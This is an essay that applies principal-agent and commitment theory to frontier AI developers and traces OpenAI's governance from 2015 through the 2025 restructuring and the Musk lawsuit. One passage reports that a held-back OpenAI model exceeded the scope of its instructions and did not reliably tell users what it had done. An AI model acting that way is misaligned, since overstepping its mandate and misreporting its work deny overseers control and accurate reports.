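# How far interdependence and commitment mechanisms constrain powerful AI developers

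## How dependence and binding promises are supposed to work

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems. These frontier developers largely decide when a model is safe enough to sell. Their interests overlap a good deal with the public's, since a product that works badly drives customers away. But the overlap is only partial, because a developer collects the revenue from an early release, while strangers bear much of the damage if somebody uses the model to break into a hospital's computers.

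Two kinds of arrangement might narrow that gap. One is interdependence, a relation in which each side would lose something if the other withdrew. A developer needs investors, chip suppliers, customers, skilled staff and the tolerance of governments, and any of them can try to attach conditions to their support. The other is the commitment device, an arrangement made now that makes breaking a promise later either impossible or damaging to the party that made it. Company charters, trusts that appoint directors, published safety policies, contracts and laws can all serve as commitment devices. The theory of both comes from economics and political science, and most of it was developed decades ago to study wage talks, insurance policies and kings.

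A recent decision at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, shows the conflict that the theory must address. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the delays costly and said the company would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and set up better-protected computing systems. The company's shares had started trading eleven days earlier, and its market value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day to about $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described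 the measure as a delay of the release and added that Amodei might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Together, the two articles may leave readers unsure exactly what the company had delayed.

Suppose January comes, the safety work is half done, competitors are selling and the share price is falling. The company might keep waiting because its leaders believe it should, but that is enough only while they believe it and keep their jobs. The theory is about what would keep the company waiting if either of those changed.

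### Principals and agents

Whenever one person acts for another, a problem arises because the person acting has interests of his own and usually knows more about the work. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service that involves handing over some decisions. A manager who owns a whole company pays the full price of his own extravagance. Once he has sold nine tenths of the shares, he pays only a tenth of it, so he will spend more.

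Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of having an agent act for a principal into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent spends money on bonding, which means guaranteeing that he will not do certain harmful things or that he will pay compensation if he does. The residual loss is the harm that remains after both have spent all that is worth spending. For a frontier developer, monitoring would include outside tests of its models, and bonding would include giving inspectors access or setting money aside for victims. The residual loss would be the risk the public still carries, which is almost never zero because perfect supervision would cost more than it saves.

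Applying this to AI requires one adjustment, because Jensen and Meckling treat a company as a meeting point for contracts among investors, employees, suppliers, customers and creditors, and the public at large has signed none of them. If the public is a principal at all, it has to rely on governments or on people who have contracts and happen to share its concerns. Jensen and Meckling also warn against talking about a company as if it were a person with intentions, since its conduct results from bargaining among people with conflicting aims. Asking whether Anthropic "will keep its word" therefore means asking who in and around the company could make it do so, and what they would gain or lose.

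The agent knows more than the principal in two ways. Hidden action is conduct the principal cannot observe, such as how many engineers really work on safety. Hidden information is a fact only the agent knows, such as a worrying test result.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analyzed what is lost when a principal cannot see an agent's effort. If the principal could see it, the contract could set a fixed wage for the agreed effort and a penalty for anything less. Nobody can enforce that contract if effort is hidden, so pay has to depend on results, which depend partly on luck. His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. With visible effort, the owner pays a flat wage of 1/4 and the machine runs for an average of 1 unit of time. With hidden effort, even the best contract, which pays more the longer the machine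 runs, yields an average of only 1/2. The owner could get more effort by tying pay more closely to results, but the repairman dislikes risk and would want compensation for bearing it.

Holmstrom also proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it. This is the theoretical case for audits, incident reports and outside testing, even when they are flawed. But a report that leads to no reward or penalty leaves the agent's incentives unchanged. In his solution, bonuses and penalties should also grow with the strength of the evidence that the agent did, or did not do, what he agreed to. When disasters are rare, a careless developer and a careful one will look much the same in most years, so the absence of a catastrophe provides little evidence of care, and rewards based on outcomes alone will be weak.

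OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra involved hidden information. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Outsiders learnt of them from a newspaper report and a company statement. If OpenAI had released the model and said nothing, a customer would have had no easy way to find out what the researchers knew.

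### Work that nobody can measure

Rewarding agents for what can be measured can make matters worse by drawing effort away from what can't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill the basic skills that the tests measure and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests miss. Similarly, a factory worker on piece rates may produce more by letting quality slip or wearing out the machines.

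In the model, the burden of the agent's work depends on the total attention he gives to all his tasks, so spending more time on one leaves less for the others. Raising the reward for a measured task draws time away from the rest. The harder a task is to measure, therefore, the weaker the reward should be for every other task that competes with it. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even when part of the work can be measured well.

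AI development has both sorts of task, since revenue, users and benchmark scores are easy to measure and the chance that a model will do serious harm next year is not. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its instructions and getting it to avoid laziness and persist when a task gets difficult. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessors but fell short on staying within scope and on telling users what it had done. Customers notice a lazy model within hours, while one that exceeds its authority once in several thousand tasks may go unnoticed for months. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis would predict this pattern, although one cannot tell from a single model whether commercial rewards produced it, and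 OpenAI did catch the fault.

Their analysis suggests two remedies besides flat pay. The principal can restrict the competing activity instead of rewarding the neglected one, as employers do when they forbid outside work in jobs where performance is hard to judge. A rule that bars release until certain tests are complete is a restriction of this kind. The principal can also split the jobs, so that one person does the measurable work for a bonus and another does the rest for a salary. At an AI developer, that would mean having safety staff whose pay and promotion do not depend on launch dates.

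### One agent, several principals

The discussion so far has assumed a single principal, but a frontier developer answers to several who want different things, a situation economists call common agency. Investors want returns, and customers want capable, cheap products. Governments may want security, tax revenue or a lead over other countries. Having several principals might improve oversight, because together they could notice more than one would, or weaken it, because the developer could always find one who approves of what it does.

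This argument is old in company law, where it concerns stakeholders, meaning everyone a company affects, including workers, suppliers and neighbours as well as shareholders. Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, finds three obstacles to running a company for all of them. First, investors lend less when they lack control, because the company can credibly pledge less of its income to them. Second, decisions stall when the people who share control have different interests and suspect one another's proposals. Third, management loses a clear mission. The welfare of employees or customers has no accounting measure or market price, as profit does, so a manager with a duty to everybody can justify nearly anything. For example, he can justify an expensive takeover by the jobs it saves, or a supply contract for his brother-in-law by the cleanliness of the brother-in-law's factory.

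*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) takes the criticism further. Many American states passed laws in the 1980s and 1990s that let directors weigh the interests of employees, suppliers and communities when selling a company. Working with Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the terms of more than a hundred such sales. They found that corporate leaders had bargained for higher gains for shareholders and benefits for themselves, but had generally obtained nothing for anyone else. They attribute this to incentives, since directors' and executives' pay and careers depend on shareholder value, and only shareholders vote. The only sure effect of a duty that stakeholders cannot enforce is therefore to make managers less accountable to shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that hoping for voluntary good conduct may delay laws that would give stakeholders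 real protection.

Not everyone accepts this. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which had long urged companies to abandon the primacy of shareholders, defended stakeholder governance in *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020). Magill, Quinzii and Rochet make a more formal argument in *A Theory of the Stakeholder Corporation* (2015). In their model, companies that serve only shareholders spend too little on preventing risks that also fall on workers and consumers, and instructing managers to maximise the welfare of all three groups can correct this. To make that welfare measurable, they give employees and consumers new property rights whose value managers must count. The result is fully efficient only when there is a single firm, and several firms develop frontier AI.

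Company sales provide good evidence of what leaders do when they have full discretion, but a sale is an unusual moment, because many of the leaders are about to leave and have little to gain from workers' goodwill. The two sides also disagree less about aims than it appears, since Bebchuk and Tallarita say they want stakeholders protected and doubt only the method. The two sides disagree about whether anyone other than shareholders can remove managers, sue them or cut their pay. This question applies directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect little from writing a purpose into a company's documents if shareholders alone still elect the board. Their argument is weaker against an arrangement that lets some other body choose directors,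 provided that this body wants to use that power.

### Binding oneself

If outsiders cannot supervise a developer well, perhaps the developer can bind itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why giving up a freedom can be an advantage. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. If he merely says that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now be worse off paying $19,000 than not buying, and the seller, who knows about the bet, has to take the lower price or lose the sale. An army that burns the bridges behind it makes its threat to fight believable in the same way, because the enemy knows that it cannot retreat.

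The house buyer uses commitment to take something from somebody else, but people can also commit themselves through promises to make cooperation possible. Schelling's example is the right to be sued, a legal privilege of corporations that looks like a burden. A company that no one could sue could not borrow or sign contracts, because no one would trust it. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, draws a similar distinction between credible threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage, and credible commitments, which are mutual acts that protect a relationship and generally serve efficiency. A safety promise can serve either purpose. It protects the public if it holds back a dangerous product, and it gives the developer an edge if its main effect is to win trust that competitors then lack.

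Even well-intentioned actors need such devices because of time inconsistency, which means that the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away and the government would not have to spend the money. But once houses stand on the plain, it makes sense for the government to protect them. People can work this out in advance, so they build. The plan fails because the government chooses the best course at each date, even though it has not lied or changed its values.

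A developer's early promise to hold back dangerous models attracts cautious staff, reassures customers and may persuade legislators that regulation can wait. By the time a dangerous model exists, the developer has already received most of those benefits but can still profit from releasing the model. The promise is a credible commitment only if something makes keeping it the developer's best option at that point.

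Schelling adds two practical requirements. First, compliance must be visible. When it is not, the parties have to base the bargain on something they can see, as employers do when they pay salesmen by commission because they cannot observe skill or effort. Second, the terms should leave as little room as possible for judgment. If the line between keeping and breaking a promise is vague and enforcement would hurt both sides, both will find reasons to say nobody crossed it. A promise to stop training at a stated test score meets these requirements better than a promise to stop when risks become "unacceptable". But it also gives a developer a reason to focus on the score and neglect the risk, so the multitask problem returns.

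### Hostages

An old way to make a promise credible is to hand over something valuable and forfeit it if the promise is broken. Kings once gave their relatives as hostages. Modern equivalents are a deposit, a fine agreed in advance, or a stake that loses its value when the promise is broken.

Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, sets out the logic as a game. One player decides whether to trust another. If she does, he decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it, and he gains more by abusing it. She foresees this and refuses to trust him, which leaves both worse off than if she had trusted him and he had honoured it. The outcome can change if, before she decides, he can post a hostage, something he loses if he abuses her trust. If the hostage is worth more to him than the extra he would gain from abuse, he will honour her trust, so she can safely give it. He posts the hostage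 voluntarily because she would not trust him without it.

Raub's simple version assumes that a breach always costs the hostage. Real breaches often escape notice or punishment. Let G be the gain from the breach, H the value of the hostage to the party that posts it, and p the probability, between 0 and 1, that somebody detects the breach and enforces the forfeit. A developer that breaks its promise gains G and expects to lose p times H. It therefore keeps the promise if

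pH ≥ G.

If a developer would gain 10 by breaking a promise and punishment is certain, the threat of losing a hostage worth 10 is enough to deter it. If the chance of detection and punishment is one in two, the hostage must be worth 20, and if it is one in ten, 100. Heavier penalties can in principle make up for a low chance of detection, but only up to what the developer can pay. Schelling's contractor without assets cannot make a binding promise, because no one could collect anything from him after he lost the lawsuit. Even a very rich company reaches that limit if the gain or the harm is large enough.

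A hostage works best when it is valuable to the party that gives it and of little use to the party that holds it, because a holder who valued it might be tempted to declare a breach and keep it. But a holder with nothing to gain may not bother to enforce the forfeit, and may even prefer to overlook a breach if enforcement would end a profitable relationship. Critics of hostage arguments, including Williamson's, have pointed out that the threat to take the hostage must also be credible. Raub's game avoids this problem by making the forfeit automatic. In practice, someone has to carry it out, so the analysis should include that person's incentives.

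Raub also acknowledges that actual hostages tend to be modest. An employee may agree to repay part of the cost of his training if he leaves early, but seldom all of it, let alone several times that amount. One reason is that people are reluctant to post a large hostage they could lose through no fault of their own. A developer could raise the same objection to a fine for accidents it tried to prevent.

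### Reputation

The prospect of future dealings can take the place of a hostage. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because each side values those dealings, which a breach would destroy, more than the gain from cheating now.

Let L be what the developer loses each year after a breach, through departing customers and staff, dearer capital and less patient regulators. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit that arrives a year from now. A δ of 0.95 means that next year's 100 is worth 95 today. If the losses start next year and never end, their value today is

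Lδ + Lδ² + Lδ³ + … = Lδ/(1 − δ),

and the developer keeps its promise if

G ≤ Lδ/(1 − δ).

If L = 1 and δ = 0.95, the threatened loss is worth 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the developer does better to keep its promise than to break it for a gain of 10. If the developer expects its reputation to matter for only three more years, the loss falls to 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 2.7, and it does better to break the promise for the same gain. With these numbers, the developer has to expect its reputation to matter for at least fifteen more years before keeping the promise is the better choice.

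This matters for AI because some leaders of these companies believe that a few years will settle which company leads and how much power the technology brings. A developer's behaviour depends on how long a future its leaders expect, whether or not they are right. Raub uses the term "golden opportunity" for a single breach so attractive that no later sanction outweighs it, and a breach that won a decisive lead in AI could plausibly be one.

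The figure of 19 also assumes that everyone learns of the breach. If the chance of that is one in two, the expected loss falls to 9.5, which is less than the gain of 10. The figure further assumes that the relationship would otherwise last forever. A one-in-ten chance each year that it ends for some unrelated reason lowers the effective δ to 0.855 and the expected loss to about 5.9. A known final date is worse still. In the last year a breach leads to no later loss, so nobody trusts the promise that year. A breach in the year before then carries no penalty either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so nobody trusts the promise even at the start.

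Schelling suggests dividing a large promise into small steps, so that the temptation to break it is small at each one. Two parties who have each promised a million dollars to the Red Cross, on condition that the other pays too, can contribute in small instalments and stop as soon as the other misses one. Neither ever risks more than one instalment. A developer could likewise agree to have its model checked at intervals during training, so that it could not get the whole gain from breaking the agreement at any one step. The method works only if the gain can be divided. If most of the value comes from the last step, the temptation to break the agreement at that step is nearly as large as it would be without the earlier checks.

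### Sharing power in order to be believed

A ruler with unlimited power has trouble borrowing money because nobody can make him repay it. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over taxation and the courts became more independent of the Crown, so the king could no longer cancel his debts at will. These limits made lenders more willing to lend to the Crown, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, a sum that earlier kings could not have raised.

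Medieval merchant guilds offer a parallel. A ruler who wanted foreign traders to come to his city had to convince them that he would not rob them once they arrived. According to a summary at adambrown.info of work by Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Weingast, rulers made their promises of protection credible by giving guilds rights and an effective organisation. Trade grew after guilds formed, which favours this account over the rival explanation that guilds were cartels, since cartels would have reduced trade. But once states could guarantee merchants' safety by themselves, the guilds that survived often came to seek privileges for their members.

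A developer can share power in the same way by giving an independent body the right to appoint directors or veto a release. This puts the decision in other hands, whereas a hostage only changes what the developer stands to lose by its choice. As the guilds show, such a body has interests of its own and may outlive its purpose. It may also struggle to keep its powers. The English Parliament could defend its new powers because it controlled money that the Crown needed, but a board or trust with no such resource holds its powers only as long as others choose to respect them.

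### Changing the terms

Every device described so far can fail through renegotiation, when those with the power to change the terms do so after the commitment is made. Schelling noticed that in his own example, the seller of the house can offer the third party who holds the $5,000 bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to accept $16,000 if he refuses. If the seller did that, the third party would collect nothing, so he does better by taking the small sum. Once everyone with a stake in the bet can bargain together, it no longer binds the buyer.

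The buyer can make renegotiation harder in two ways. He can bet with so many people that assembling them all isn't worth the effort, or with an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. Corporate debt illustrates the first. A company that owes money to thousands of scattered bondholders cannot easily ask them all for easier terms, so its promise to pay is firmer than a promise to one friendly bank.

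By this standard, the weakest commitment is a published policy that its author can rewrite alone. The author has no third party to compensate and risks only its reputation. A contract between a developer and one investor is stronger, but the two can amend it whenever both prefer to, and the public, which may have benefited from the old terms, has no say. A law is stronger still, because changing it takes a legislature.

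A commitment can also erode without any formal amendment. Schelling describes how a party that wants to retreat looks for an "excuse", a reinterpretation of the original promise that makes the retreat look consistent with it. Such an excuse is easy to find when the promise is worded vaguely.

The terms of a promise sometimes need to change. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Its tests may be out of date within a year, and a developer that stuck to them would protect no one. But a sound revision and one that merely suits the developer can look alike from outside. Knowing who has to agree to changes is therefore more useful for judging the strength of a promise than knowing how firmly it was first worded.

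### What dependence adds, and where it stops

The losses in both formulas are mostly imposed by other people. L is large because customers can leave and staff can resign, and a court or a counterparty can collect H. A developer that needed nobody would have no reputation worth protecting and would fear no forfeit. This is the basic case for thinking that interdependence constrains power. Interdependence also has some advantages over formal promises. Partners can withdraw without proving a breach in court, they can react to conduct that no contract foresaw, and if the developer needs all of them, no particular partner has to be trusted.

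A partner's leverage depends on both sides' outside options, meaning what each would have if it left the relationship. A chip supplier with a queue of other buyers can refuse a developer, but a cloud company that has built data centres for one customer cannot refuse that customer without leaving the buildings empty. When each side depends on the other, neither may dare to make a threat, and conduct that a threat might have prevented can continue.

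The more important limit is that partners pull a developer towards their own interests, which may not be the public's. During the disputes of autumn 2026, CBS News reports, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips developers depend on, dismissed warnings about human extinction as "doomsday narratives". President Trump called the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax" and rejected calls for stronger guardrails, although Scripps News reports that several leading companies, including Anthropic, later signed an agreement with him to police their own models. New shareholders who paid a price based on rapid growth also have reason to dislike a long pause. Partners like these may constrain a developer tightly while pushing it to go faster. Competitors add to the pressure, since a developer loses less by pausing when its rivals pause too.

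Dependence also constrains a developer only while it needs its partners. Early on, it may need a particular investor's money, a particular supplier's chips and a few hundred researchers it could not replace. If it grows rich enough to pay for its own computing, or its models begin to do the researchers' work, it has better alternatives to its old partners and they lose leverage. The constraint would then weaken as the developer became more powerful. A commitment device can in principle keep the developer constrained during that period, if the partners insist on it while they are still needed and the developer cannot undo it later.

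Five questions follow from all this, and they can be put to any arrangement that claims to restrain a frontier developer.

1. Who benefits? A constraint can be strong and serve an investor, a supplier or the managers themselves. The public gains only where its interest coincides with that of whoever holds the lever, or where the lever is in the hands of somebody with a duty to the public.

2. Who can see a breach? This sets p, and it covers hidden information as well as hidden action. If the developer is the only source of evidence about its own conduct, p may be close to zero however large the penalty.

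3. Who can punish it? Legal power is one half of the answer. The other half is whether the person who holds that power would be better off using it when the time came, given what he stands to lose himself.

4. Who can change the terms? If the developer can do so alone, the promise is worth as much as its reputation. If others must agree, it matters what the developer could offer them for their consent.

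5. Does the constraint hold when the gain from breach is largest? G is not a fixed number. It rises with the capability of the model and with the lead it would bring, so a promise that a developer has kept through ten minor temptations may never have met the one it was made for.

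## OpenAI's nonprofit control, from 2015 to the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first safeguard was its legal form. The founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a charity, so it had no owners. Nobody could buy shares in it, draw its profits or vote out its directors, who chose their own successors. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said the founders had thought this the best form for their mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in 2017 that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", as quoted in *An Open Letter*, published in April 2025 by Not For Private Gain, a coalition opposed to OpenAI's restructuring.

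The beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit are all of humanity, who cannot instruct or dismiss its directors, so the law appoints a representative for them. In Delaware this is the state's attorney general, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains. The attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its offices and holds assets, also supervises charities.

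Training large models soon required more money than donors were giving. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment, and put it under the charity's board. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with everything above the cap going to the charity. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but it had little effect on daily conduct, because until returns reached it, investors gained from each extra dollar of profit as they would in any company.

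Until 2025, restraint depended on OpenAI's board. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the mission took priority over profit in every decision and the charity controlled the subsidiary's management. The charity alone was to govern any AGI that OpenAI built, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

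On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Its six members were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders made up the majority. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, removed Brockman as chairman and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive.

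The board had the legal power to do all of this. It could dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, and no investor had a vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learnt of the decision shortly before the public did.

The board's decision to remove Altman was less sudden than it looked. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, hidden information was an acute problem for the directors, since they depended on the chief executive for most of what they knew about the company.

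Over the weekend investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. The board instead appointed another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. On Monday 20 November employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late the next day OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo the only director remaining from the old one. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

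Two circumstances made the letter hard to resist. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the deal in doubt. Many of them were therefore defending their own savings as well as a leader they trusted, and the signatures don't show which mattered more. Microsoft's offer, which the letter described as open to all staff, also gave them a better alternative to staying, because they could move together and continue their work instead of scattering among several employers.

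The directors had no comparable alternative. If they held firm, they would keep undisputed legal control of a company with almost no staff. Unlike the English Parliament after 1688, OpenAI's board controlled very little that Microsoft and the staff could not reproduce elsewhere.

People who regard Altman's return as a rescue can point to the review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors dismissed him because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had also given staff almost no explanation. If the directors had won, much of OpenAI's work would probably have continued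 inside Microsoft, with ordinary shareholders and no charity in charge, which would have been hard to reconcile with the mission.

Those who think the stakeholders defeated a safeguard reply that OpenAI had put a charity in control so that people with money at stake could not overrule it, and that those people overruled it in five days. They also consider lack of candour a safety matter, because part-time directors cannot supervise what they don't hear about. Toner testified that the mission was "deeply related" to safety, as Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports. According to Piedmont Exedra, three witnesses in the same trial each suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. They included a director who had voted for the dismissal and an expert on nonprofit governance.

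Both accounts can be right, since the pressure that reversed a poor decision could also have reversed a good one. They differ on what would have happened if the directors had shown the staff evidence of a dangerous model. Some employees had joined because of the mission and might have refused to sign, but the share sale and the offer from Microsoft would still have given staff reasons to sign. The board could not sustain an unexplained decision against its staff and its main partner, and it remains unknown whether it could have sustained one it had explained.

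### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more say over the company than any minority shareholder. The board, which held the power to control the company and was supposed to use it for the public's benefit, was itself renegotiating the arrangement.

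OpenAI could not complete the restructuring on its own, because the law restricts what a charity may do with its assets. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* cites California cases under which a charity's assets must be used only for its charitable purposes and the attorney general must enforce that rule. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan, and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In April 2025 Not For Private Gain asked both of them to stop the restructuring, and on 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

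The Delaware Department of Justice says the two attorneys general prompted this reversal. The department has an interest in taking credit, and OpenAI was also facing a public campaign and a lawsuit by Elon Musk. But unlike the campaigners, the attorneys general could contest the transaction in court on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries and leave investors unsure what they owned. They held no shares that would become worthless if the deal failed, and a rival could not acquire their authority by hiring them.

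They did have interests of their own. The California Attorney General's announcement of the outcome, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), listed OpenAI's promise to remain in California beside its promises on safety and charitable assets.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The table below condenses a longer comparison by Not For Private Gain.

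| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | In all decisions | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the subsidiary | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
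| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a warrant |

The nonprofit's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, which valued the company at about $500 billion. The warrant gives the nonprofit more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. If the number of shares stayed the same, a tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The objection has merit, but the old structure had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit was to receive everything above the cap and so also stood to gain from enormous profits.

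### What the California memorandum binds

OpenAI signed a memorandum of commitments with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware obtained most of the same commitments. Under clause 2, the nonprofit appoints and can remove the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special class of shares, Class N. Under clause 7, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares with a vote on directors.

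Under Clause 8, directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". This largely avoids Tirole's objection to managers with several duties, because the directors have one goal on these issues. Much then depends on which issues count as safety and security, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never publicly defined them.

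Clauses 9 to 11 cover the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. The company must give the committee, by contract, an effective right to approve actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings and see board papers. In the law review article *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen discuss requiring AI startups to have a board committee on security and safety.

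Several clauses are meant to give the company's overseers the information and resources they need. The company must give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable (clause 13). Within a year, at least one more director must serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's (clause 14). The company must publish a report on its mission at least once a year (clause 17), and its senior people must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter (clause 18).

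Clause 19 requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to examine such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that omits material facts does not count as filed. But the notice requirement gives the attorney general no veto, only three weeks to negotiate or go to court before the nonprofit can consent.

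The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes over OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general (clause 24), and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent (clause 27). These terms make the memorandum much more binding than a published policy. But it sets no fine, and OpenAI posted no deposit that it would forfeit for a breach, so the penalty would be whatever a court ordered. The two parties can also agree to loosen the terms, and because the attorney general is elected, Bonta's successor may have different priorities.

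The nonprofit's own board retains a good deal of discretion. Clause 2 expressly lets it decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Giving them up would end the nonprofit's powers under clauses 2 and 7, which last only while it holds the shares. This would probably count as a change of control and so require 21 days' notice, and the directors would still owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. The board can also agree to a new mission once the notice period has ended, or narrow the safety committee's authority after telling the attorney general. The company's board decides which of its own members are independent (clause 15).

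According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the nonprofit may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, holders of about nine tenths of the remaining shares (66.7 out of 74) would have to vote for it. That fraction falls as new share issues dilute the nonprofit.

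The same coalition raises the possibility that the nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board, are loyal mainly to the company. Their power to appoint the company's directors would then chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, and Bebchuk and Tallarita's warning about stakeholder governance would apply. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering such powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk.

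### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, sued as a donor to enforce the original promise. His *Second Amended Complaint Musk v. Altman* (2025) described OpenAI as a charity committed to safety and transparency and contained at least sixteen counts. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that two of them went to trial in spring 2026 against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. These were breach of a charitable trust, meaning the use of charitable gifts for something other than their purpose, and unjust enrichment.

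Musk testified that he had given OpenAI $38 million. He sought as much as $134 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. OpenAI argued that he was mainly trying to damage a competitor.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that both claims had been brought too late. Under the verdict form, they had to skip the remaining questions on any late claim, so they never considered the merits. The jury was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this type, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding two days later, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case.

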